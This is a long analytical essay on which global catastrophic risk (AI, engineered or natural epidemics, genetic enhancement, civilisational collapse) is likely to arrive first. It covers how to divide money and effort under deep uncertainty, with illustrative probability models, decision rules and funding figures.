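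One idea for reducing the total risk is to build AI before other dangerous technologies, so that humanity faces only one great danger and then has AI's help with the rest. McAleese compares a 10% risk from AI with an 8% risk from all other new sources. Facing both gives a total risk of about 17%, but if AI came first and removed the others, the total would be 10%. However, hurrying AI leaves less time for alignment. If each lost year adds one percentage point to the risk from AI, bringing AI forward by about seven years would cancel the advantage. For that reason, McAleese does not think speeding up AI is reliably beneficial.

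A safer idea is differential technological development, Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This changes the order in which technologies arrive without losing any time for alignment. For example, governments could require checks on DNA orders before gene synthesis gets much cheaper, and install germ-killing lamps before novices can make a virus.

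People could also influence the order in which different uses of AI appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies choose which projects to fund, so good forecasting and negotiating tools could arrive before or after tools for persuasion and attack. They want governments to let officials use the best models sooner, since even a few extra months of help could matter when events are moving fast.

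Another proposal is to start the period of rapid progress earlier to make it less abrupt. If developers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once later. This could help institutions keep up, but it would also give alignment researchers less time, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The main doubt about all such plans is that no one can make every country follow them, and a country that slows down may let a rival go first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead states to pause. Its model compares what a country expects to gain from racing with what it would lose if superintelligence were misaligned, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe. As a rough illustration, racing at that risk is a bad bet if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about seven times the expected gain. The result depends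 on whether leaders believe the risk estimate and how far ahead or behind they think they are.

A pause can also backfire. Bostrom warns that developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and a worldwide ban might become permanent or require oppressive enforcement. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading company uses its lead to do extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he put the leaders' advantage at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

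Governments and scientists have delayed some technologies. The US Congress has blocked trials of edited embryos for about a decade, and researchers who once hoped to make mirror life have stopped trying. In both cases, unlike with AI, few people had money at stake and almost nobody feared that a rival would gain power by going ahead. AI is also such a general technology that speeding up only its good uses is hard, since a model that can design a vaccine may also be able to supply much of the information an attacker needs. People therefore have a better chance of delaying mirror life until after advanced AI arrives than of delaying advanced AI until enhanced children have grown up.

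## How reliable can such a ranking be?

If governments can delay AI or ban mirror life, the order in which the four problems arrive depends partly on future decisions. It also depends on unknown facts, such as how hard it is to grow a human egg from a stem cell. Some parts of such a ranking deserve much more trust than others.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the rest. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six without rolling the die, because the faces of a fair die are alike. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire by counting how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few past decisions are similar enough to count. The manufacturer has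 to guess both the outcome and how reliable that guess is.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined uncertainty as deep when analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, which model describes how the future will unfold, what probabilities to put into it, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. Walker and colleagues treated depth as a matter of degree in *Defining uncertainty* (2003). In a later version of their scale, people facing mild uncertainty can still use probabilities. With deeper uncertainty they can only list some plausible futures, and at the deepest level they know only that they don't know.

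| Problem | Agreement on the model | Agreement on probabilities | Agreement on value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Little: people dispute whether automated research would speed itself up | Little: medians run from 2028 to about 2057, partly because definitions differ | Little: people dispute how to weigh those now alive against future generations |
| Natural epidemics | Good | Fair | Good |
| Engineered epidemics | Partial: the biology is clearer than what attackers will do | Little: the middle half of one panel's estimates spanned a 200-fold range | Good |
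| Genetic enhancement | Good on how long children take to grow up, poor on social effects | Little: the strong methods are unproven and laws may change | Little: some people hope for what others fear |
| Collapse | Little: rival theories blame resources, inequality or sudden shocks | Little | Good on the immediate harm, poor on whether survivors would recover |

Only natural epidemics put forecasters in a position close to an insurer's. AI meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty, so it is one of the hardest problems to rank, even though most forecasters put it first.

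### How often the order reverses

Even correct forecasts can give the wrong order. Suppose two independent events have constant hazards, with medians of 12 and 30 years. A constant hazard is inversely proportional to the median. While neither event has happened, the chance that the event with the later median will come first is its share of the total hazard:

(1/30) ÷ (1/12 + 1/30) = 12/42 ≈ 29%.

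A forecaster who had both medians exactly right would therefore still get the order wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The order is more reliable if the hazards rise over time, because each event is then more likely to happen close to its median. If both hazards are proportional to time raised to the power *k* − 1, the chance of a reversal is

1/(1 + 2.5^*k*),

where 2.5 is the ratio of the medians. The table keeps the medians at 12 and 30 years throughout.

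| How the hazards change | Chance that the event with the later median comes first |
|---|---|
| Both fall with the square root of time | 39% |
| Both stay constant | 29% |
| Only the earlier event's hazard rises, in proportion to time | 25% |
| Only the later event's hazard rises, in proportion to time | 23% |
| Both rise in proportion to time | 14% |
| Both rise with the square of time | 6% |

A hazard can reasonably fall even while the technology keeps improving. If transformative AI still hasn't arrived in 2050, it is probably harder to build than people thought, and they should lower their estimate of the chance that it arrives in 2051. This is why a forecast with a long tail, like Ord's, makes reversals more common.

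The events may also depend on one another. AI could speed up biology after it arrives, but that can't change whether AI came first. Such dependence can still make the medians misleading. Suppose the event expected later has a median of 30 years, which already allows for its hazard tripling once the other event has happened. Its hazard before the other event must then be lower than if the two were independent, and it comes first only 17% of the time. Someone who forecasts an engineered epidemic for the 2050s because they expect AI to help cause it has already assumed that AI comes first.

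Events can also share a cause. If half of the later event's hazard comes from shocks that would set off both at once, the event expected earlier comes first 67% of the time, the one expected later comes first 17% of the time, and they arrive together 17% of the time. Collapse is especially likely to coincide with another event. A general slowdown that halves both hazards delays both events but leaves the chance that the later one comes first at 29%.

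### Where the errors come from

Changing the definition of a marker event can move its date by decades. If "strongly enhanced" meant any child whose parents chose among embryos by polygenic score, the first sizeable group might reach working age in the early 2040s. That would be earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute experts' median date for AI, but later than Ord's. If it meant a gain of 30 IQ points, the date would be 2060 at the earliest. Neither threshold is wrong, so people who disagree about the order should check that they mean the same events.

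The lack of similar past cases also causes error, because the estimate depends on which looser comparison is chosen. Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that people can always find similar cases if they define "similar" loosely enough. Farming and industry transformed human life twice in about 12,000 years, a rate of roughly 0.02% a year. The personal computer and the internet transformed office work twice in about fifty years, or 4% a year. An estimate for AI based on the second pair is more than 200 times higher than one based on the first. Knight suggested looking instead at how often the person making the judgement had been right before, but few people have a record of forecasts over decades, and the existing records are mixed.

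Models also leave out relevant factors. Most forecasts of passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel between England and France did not account for cheap airlines and ferry price cuts. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it carried fewer passengers than predicted. A forecaster can allow for such omissions without knowing what is missing. Suppose a model gives AI a 90% chance of coming before some other event, but there is a one in five chance that the model is no better than a coin toss. The overall chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

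The list may also omit whole problems. Nobody listing global dangers in 1930 could have known much about nuclear weapons, because chemists discovered fission only in 1938. An omission makes the top-ranked problem less likely to come first, although it doesn't change the order of the listed problems. In the example with constant hazards, the event with a median of 12 years comes first 71% of the time. A forgotten third event with a median of 30 years lowers that to 56%, and a fourth with the same median lowers it to 45%.

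Finally, forecasts change what people do. Lempert and colleagues consider this a defining difficulty of long-range planning, since the people who live in the future will help to shape it. Suppose an epidemic has a 30% chance if nobody gives a warning, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts preparation that cuts the risk by half a point. Publishing 30% would cut the risk to 15%, making the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 20% would be correct once people had acted on it, although publishing 30% would save more lives. Forecasts can also make events happen sooner, as when investors who expect powerful AI by 2030 pay for the data centres that make it possible.

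A warning that prevents harm may later look like a false alarm, which is one way advice based on predictions could lose people's trust. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, sees a danger of losing trust whenever experts predict under deep uncertainty.

### Do lists of hazards mislead?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to listing hazards separately, which they see as a problem beyond errors in the dates. The harm a hazard does also depends on how many people it reaches, how vulnerable they are and how they respond, and one disaster can set off another.

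Their examples include a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles might not be catastrophic on their own. But if a war or a solar storm stopped the programme for long enough, the warming it had been preventing would arrive quickly. Someone who assessed the programme and the storm separately would miss this. Cremer and Kemp would therefore ask how much climate change adds to the total risk, given the state of the world, and think it naive to ask whether it is an existential risk. They also suspect that speculative dangers such as AI have an advantage in such lists, because there is less evidence to rule out a story in which AI kills everyone.

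Cremer and Kemp also question whose values the lists reflect. They say the field grew out of a "techno-utopian" outlook, whose supporters hope for enhanced or digital successors to present-day humans, want as many happy lives as possible, and give priority to the very distant future. Few people hold all of these views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second view. Bostrom's early definition of existential catastrophe would cover a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put that in the same category as extinction.

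These values matter most for genetic enhancement, which some people in the field see as part of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp fear that it could create a biological caste system. They also warn that governments can use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers. The nuclear threat led the United States to give one person the authority to launch an attack. Leaders could misuse a ranking of catastrophes by timing in the same way.

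Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may be correct, that studying unseen dangers always takes some speculation, and that most people would agree extinction is bad. They also want research on individual hazards to continue.

The order of the dangers doesn't depend entirely on this small group's outlook. Few of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, yet they also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction by 2100. Their probabilities were much lower, which fits the suspicion that the field exaggerates the danger. Most of the dates also don't depend on ethical views. People who disagree about the value of digital minds can still agree on when AI will double the rate of technological progress.

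One of their criticisms was that the field took dangerous technologies to be inevitable and rarely considered stopping them. They cited a 1976 treaty against weather warfare as evidence that governments can do so. This criticism has become less accurate as proposals to slow or ban advanced AI have become common among people who worry about it.

Their point about shared vulnerabilities still applies, particularly to epidemics and collapse, because the strength of hospitals, food supplies and governments largely determines how many people die in either.

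### Can anyone tell which work does good?

A ranking by date doesn't show which work would do the most good. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the worry that nobody could ever know this. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. What those children and their descendants do will matter far more than the crossing. These effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of *n* independent gains and losses of equal size typically grows in magnitude with √*n*.

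Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless because, for every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects won't. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply, denies that Greaves can separate these cases from harder ones and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

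In the harder cases, people have specific arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, possibly for generations, and there are serious arguments that this is good and that it is bad. The work ranked here has the same problem. Alignment research might prevent an AI takeover, but it might also make AI more reliable and so attract investment, bringing more dangerous systems sooner. Genetic enhancement might produce people who solve alignment, or people who build dangerous AI before it is solved.

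Philosophers sometimes represent this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alignment project directly removes one percentage point of existential risk but has a probability *p* of speeding up AI in a way that adds three points. The expected reduction in risk is 1 − 3*p* points, which is a gain of 0.4 points if *p* is 20% and a loss of 0.5 if *p* is 50%. If every value in between is reasonable, nobody can say whether the project is better than doing nothing.

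Greaves considers two rules for what people in that position may do. Under the first, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better under every reasonable set of probabilities, so they may fund the project or not. Under the second, an action is acceptable only if no alternative is better under any reasonable set of probabilities, so both choices are wrong. She finds it more promising to say there is no definite answer, which might explain why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

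DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, goes further. He thinks the range of reasonable estimates is too wide for anyone to compare two strategies by their total effects, because people have never conceived of many of the futures that matter. If he is right, the usual argument for putting one global problem ahead of another would fail, though honesty and compassion would still give people reasons to act.

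In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for criticisms of this argument. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that it received 76 essays and that the judges, who included DiGiovanni, withheld the largest prize because none of the essays had changed their minds much. Elliott Thornley won with an essay arguing that people can still rule out an action if it isn't the best under any reasonable set of probabilities. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected to requiring unanimity because one dissenting estimate can then overturn a comparison that all the others support.

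Other philosophers think people should always assign precise probabilities. Adam Elga argued for this in 2010 using two bets on the same claim. One pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But someone whose probability for the claim ranges from 10% to 80% has no clear reason to accept either bet alone, and so might turn both down. A person with a precise probability would always accept at least one.

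Precise probabilities let us compare any two options, but the comparison can still be unreliable. In the alignment example, someone who sets *p* at 30% should fund the project and someone who sets it at 35% should not, but nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between those numbers. Greaves notes that people face the same kind of doubt when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and most manage without distress. DiGiovanni replies that the doubt is much greater when the whole future is at stake.

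His argument is a serious problem for rankings based on the value of the very long-run future. It is a much smaller problem for a ranking by date, because we can estimate when a group of children will grow up without knowing what the year 3000 will be like. It is also less of a problem for the case for protecting people now alive, whose deaths in an epidemic would be bad whatever happened centuries later.

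### Which comparisons survive?

A few comparisons hold for any probabilities an informed person might reasonably choose. The safest is that AI, a great epidemic and collapse are all more likely than genetic enhancement to reach their marker events in the next twenty years. Genetic enhancement won't reach its marker event in that time, because nobody has yet had a strongly enhanced child.

Ranking AI before enhancement is nearly as safe, since the median forecasts for AI from Ord and from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both fall before 2060. Enhancement would probably come first only if governments held AI back for decades.

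AI will also probably come before an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or a collapse with some other cause. The illustrative rates used earlier for these two events add up to about 0.2% a year. Combined with Ord's forecast, they give a 6% to 14% chance that one of them comes before transformative AI. The range is wide because Ord gives a 10% chance that AI will take more than a century. If both rates were ten times higher, the chance would be about 36%, so AI would still be more likely to come first. The order becomes doubtful only if the rates are that high and AI also arrives late. At those higher rates, the chance of an epidemic or collapse by 2057 would be about 48%, close to the 50% chance of AI by then in the experts' forecast.

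The case for preparing for epidemics now doesn't depend on the ranking, and it holds whether the yearly chance is 0.05% or 1%.

Comparisons of harm are less reliable than comparisons of dates. Superforecasters and specialists agree on the most likely cause of extinction, but not on which danger is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Nor can anyone confidently rank epidemics against collapse. The fifty-year figures used earlier were 6% for a great epidemic and 4.3% for a collapse not caused by AI or disease. Doubling the chance of a large nuclear war, which is well within the range of expert disagreement, would raise the figure for collapse to 7.1% and put it ahead of epidemics.

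## How should effort be divided when the order is unknown?

Someone confident that AI will come first still has to decide how much money and how many people each problem should get now. The right split depends partly on how long the useful work on each problem takes.

### Start-by dates

Each start-by date in the table below is an illustrative date minus an illustrative lead time. Mirror life represents biological risk because an ordinary epidemic has no date to count back from.

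| Problem | Assumed date | Work | Lead time | Start-by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2038 | Better monitoring of AI agents | 2 years | 2036 |
| AI | 2038 | Training new alignment researchers until they can lead projects | 8 years | 2030 |
| Mirror life | 2045 | An enforced international ban | 5 years | 2040 |
| Enhancement | 2070 | Developing repeated embryo selection, then raising the children | 40 years | 2030 |

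Enhancement is expected to have its impact last, by 25 years, but work to produce enhanced adults by 2070 must begin six years before AI companies need to start improving their monitoring. The deadlines for starting the two kinds of AI work are also six years apart, so a single start date for all AI work makes little sense.

An early deadline for starting work on genetic enhancement is a reason to decide soon whether to start. The best choice may be not to, because AI will probably arrive before any enhanced adults could help with it.

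### Planning for a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of credible dates for transformative AI. He warns against two mistakes that he thinks are common in government. The first is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also say it may not erupt. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when AI is about to transform the world and few good responses are left.

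Planning for the single most likely period is also a mistake. In March, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later ones. On that forecast, a plan that suited only the next term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival.

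If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 an investment crash may have removed some of today's leading companies, and US export controls may have pushed China to build a better chip industry. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that suit only present conditions, and to avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

If transformative AI arrives late, slow projects would also have time to produce results. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, but a project like that achieves little in its first three years. Ord's main example is a book with a five-year lead time. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book has about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to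 come later.

The loss is larger for projects whose benefits arrive gradually. If a book's influence were spread evenly over the ten years after those first five, a little under 60% of it would come before transformative AI under Ord's forecast. The loss is larger still for anyone who expects AI sooner. Under Kokotajlo's latest median, a five-year project would keep less than half its value.

Ord adds that work on AI safety may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. A book that keeps 80% of its value must be 1.25 times as good as a quick project to match it. If the shortage of workers doubles the value of quick work done now, the book must be 2.5 times as good. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, since a person's best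 option is often several times better than their next best.

### Three rules for choosing

Ord's argument uses probabilities, which people can't agree on under deep uncertainty. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need fewer probabilities. The table below compares three ways to split a budget between alignment and preparedness (here, epidemic defences and food reserves). The points, which are invented, show how much good each split would do.

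| Split | AI comes first | Epidemic or collapse comes first | Enhancement comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly alignment | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Half and half | 70 | 50 | 55 |
| Mostly preparedness | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Genetic enhancement can come first only if AI arrives late. In that case, alignment research done today loses much of its relevance, and the world is exposed to epidemics and war for longer.

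The first rule is to choose the division of effort with the highest expected value. Suppose the three orders have probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, and spending mostly on alignment scores 100, 10 and 30 points under them. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 77 points.

The second rule, which uses no probabilities, is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is how many fewer points a choice scores than the best choice would have scored in the same circumstances. If an epidemic comes first, someone who put most of their effort into alignment gets 10 points instead of a possible 80, a regret of 70.

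The third rule, robust satisficing, is to decide what result would be good enough and then pick the option that achieves it under the widest set of conditions. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a replacement for maximising expected value when people know too little to do that honestly.

| Split | Expected value | Largest regret | Orders with at least 60 points |
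|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly alignment | **77** | 70 | 1 |
| Half and half | 65 | **30** | 1 |
| Mostly preparedness | 48 | 60 | **2** |

Each rule recommends a different split, and each has a weakness that the same table can show.

The choice with the highest expected value is not very sensitive to the probabilities here. If the other two orders keep their relative chances, spending mostly on alignment is best whenever AI has more than a 50% chance of coming first. The invented points are a bigger problem, because if alignment research were about half as useful, making the first column 50, 45 and 35, the half-and-half split would have the highest expected value.

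The regret rule ignores probabilities even when people have good estimates of them, so it would still recommend half and half if AI were 99% likely to come first. Adding an option that the rule itself rates poorly can also change its recommendation. For example, adding a fourth split that spends everything on preparedness and scores 0, 120 and 10 raises the largest regret for half and half to 70, so the rule then favours spending mostly on preparedness.

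The choice under robust satisficing depends on what counts as good enough. If 50 points is enough, half and half wins because it is acceptable in all three orders. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), examines the rule as used with Robust Decision Making, a set of methods that Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. One of the paper's two challenges is that the rule may seem sensible only because people are quietly relying on probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

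The example supports that suspicion. Spending mostly on preparedness is acceptable in two of the three orders, but those two have a combined probability of only 30%, and counting orders treats all three as equally likely. The count also depends on how the planner divides up the future. Suppose the planner replaced "AI comes first" with three cases, for arrival in the 2020s, the 2030s and later, with the same points in each. The other two splits would then each be acceptable in three cases out of five, and preparedness in two.

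Mogensen and Thorstad also question why anyone should settle for an acceptable result when they could seek the best one and still give weight to robustness. In the example, the threshold of 60 points makes 59 a failure and 60 a success, although they hardly differ, and treats 60 and 100 as equally good. A fixed threshold makes more sense for something like a food reserve, where people either have enough to survive or don't.

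*Tough enough?* also gives reasons in favour of the rule, some of them from voting theory. Each possible future can be treated as a voter who approves every acceptable option, and the rule as choosing the option with the most approval. But then we have to decide who gets a vote, which is the same problem as deciding how to divide up the future.

The methods may be more useful for improving the options than for choosing among them. In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*'s example of a flood wall, planners test several designs against many plausible futures, see where each one fails, invent new designs, and test again. Planners who did this with the budget would notice that spending mostly on alignment does badly in an epidemic. They might then look for an addition, such as a stockpile of masks, that would prevent the worst of that failure without taking much money from alignment.

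### Work that helps in any order

Some work is useful whichever problem comes first. Food reserves would help after a nuclear war, a large eruption or an epidemic that kept farm workers at home. Pandemic preparedness also protects against collapse. 80,000 Hours warns that a disease that killed 10% of the people it infected could interrupt supply chains, cause food shortages and even lead to a breakdown of law and order. Protective equipment for essential workers would keep food, water and power available. Better institutions, such as governments that can assess a new danger quickly and keep agreements with rivals, would help control the pace of AI development, ban mirror life and prevent war.

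The objection to broad work is that it does little against any particular danger. Whether it does enough overall depends on how the total risk is divided. The illustrative fifty-year figures used earlier were 10% for an AI catastrophe, 6% for a great epidemic and 4.3% for a collapse with some other cause. A broad project that cuts each of these risks by a hundredth of its value removes about 0.2 percentage points in total. To match that, an alignment project would have to cut the risk from AI by about a fiftieth, which is twice the proportional cut, and a project on epidemics alone would need about 3.4 times the proportional cut. A broad project that is ten times weaker against each danger than a specialised one is therefore a worse choice than either, even though it helps whatever order the dangers arrive in.

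By that test, the case for improving institutions in general is weak. Governments and voters already put enormous effort into this, and one more project is unlikely to be half as effective against AI risk as a good alignment project. Narrower institutional work can pass, such as training officials to verify compliance with an agreement on AI chips. Masks and clean air do better because they work well against epidemics, and they also protect against collapse.

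Work can also focus too narrowly on one period. According to the EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, the same danger may cause harm in different ways at different times. If climate change does enormous harm in the next ten years, the cause will probably be an unforeseen feedback, whereas later harm is more likely to come from gradual warming. The entry recommends a mixture of work aimed at different periods, including work now that increases what people can do later.

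### Where the money and people go

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest grant-maker in this field. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Earlier in the year, its *Request for proposals biosecurity* projected a total of just over $100 million. That call named mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI among the biggest new threats. *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists clean air and protective equipment among the projects Coefficient Giving could fund.

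Coefficient Giving therefore spends five to seven times as much on AI as on biological risk. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025. AI and biological risk together received about two-fifths of that total.

Across all funders, the balance looks very different. 80,000 Hours estimates that about $1 billion a year is spent on AI alignment and control and $10 billion on preventing catastrophic pandemics, and describes both as upper estimates. The pandemic figure depends greatly on which spending is counted. The world spent around $130 billion on preventing and limiting outbreaks in 2024, but most of that would not help against a new engineered disease. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases or for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. 80,000 Hours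 thinks that less than $100 million a year went to the measures that seem most effective in the worst cases. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants alone have now passed that amount.

The figure used for spending on biological defence can reverse the priority. Under the logarithmic rule in Cotton-Barratt's model, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk divided by the money already spent on reducing it. This comparison uses the same fifty-year risks, treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, and assumes $1 billion a year for AI. If biological defence gets $10 billion, an extra dollar does about 17 times as much good on AI as on biological defence. If only $100 million of that is relevant, the extra dollar does six times as much good on biological defence.

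These funders give collapse much less attention, at least under that name. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million in 2025 and helped launch a $10 million group to revive philanthropy on nuclear weapons. That $10 million is about a thirty-fifth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in the same year, although the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Governments pay for diplomacy and grain stores, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of this spending reduces the risk of a worldwide collapse.

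Genetic enhancement depends mostly on start-up investors and on parents who pay for embryo tests. 80,000 Hours' list of top problems includes neither genetic enhancement nor collapse. It ranks loss of control over AI, the use of AI to seize power and engineered pandemics almost equally at the top. Conflict between great powers, one of the likelier causes of a collapse, is in the next group.

People are scarcer than money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that in 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other aspects of AI safety. Only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff is now the main limit on how much it can do. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours says the same of the whole field, and guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

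*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic has now done so. It has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The foundation linked to OpenAI expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year, but divides this among medical research, jobs, community programmes and helping society cope with AI. Only part of either sum will go to the four problems.

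Coefficient Giving is spending quickly partly to prepare for this money. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so it reasons that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. This applies a start-by argument to the organisations themselves. Coefficient Giving also follows something like Ord's advice, since one team plans for transformative AI within a few years while the others hedge across different dates.

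Funding that relies on AI fortunes could shrink suddenly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter would have guessed more than 10%. Another suggested that money for AI safety would matter much less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. That may be right for alignment, but epidemics and nuclear war would be as dangerous as before, and defences against them would lose the same donors. Funders who care about those problems have good reason to pay for stockpiles and long grants while AI shares are high.

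### Signs that should move effort

Any division of effort should change as evidence arrives, and planners can decide in advance what evidence would change it. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years. They pick a sign that they would expect to see by next year in 80% of the cases where it does, and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't. If the sign appears, the chance rises to

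(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

If the sign doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 6%. A sign that would appear half the time even when AI is far away would raise the chance only to 29%, so impressive demonstrations that people expect either way should change plans very little.

The signs below are suggestions based on the evidence for each problem.

| Problem | Sign | Change in effort |
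|---|---|---|
| AI, sooner | Models invent training methods as good as recent human ones they haven't seen | Move people from slow projects to work that pays off within a year or two |
| AI, later | The speed-up that AI gives programmers stops growing for a year | Start more projects that take five to ten years |
| Biological catastrophe | In a new trial, AI makes novices several times more likely to succeed in the laboratory | Make DNA checks compulsory and tighten access to models |
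| Biological catastrophe | Any group starts trying to build a mirror cell | Move diplomats and money to an enforceable ban |
| Enhancement | A healthy child is born from a laboratory-made egg, or Congress drops its limit on trials of edited embryos | Put more work into safety studies and laws on access |
| Collapse | Nuclear powers fight each other directly, or world cereal stocks fall far below three months' supply | Build food reserves and improve communication between rivals |

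Coefficient Giving has already shifted effort in response to signs like the first. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants expects transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience using the models. Revenue is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it could also rise because companies are finding more uses for AI that is no closer to transforming the world.

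The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed have already said how much a large improvement in the laboratory trial would raise their estimate of the risk.

A sign is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response. The birth of a child from a laboratory-made egg would come at least twenty years before any strongly enhanced person started work, so lawmakers can wait for it before settling the details. An AI model that matched human inventors might leave a year or two, enough to improve monitoring but not to train researchers. If 80,000 Hours' preferred early-warning system were running, laboratories would regularly read all the genetic material in waste water and look for any sequence growing exponentially, even from an unknown virus. That might give a few weeks' notice of an epidemic, enough to hand out masks from a stockpile but not to build factories to make more. A nuclear war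 might come with less than an hour's warning, so the food reserves would have to be in place already.
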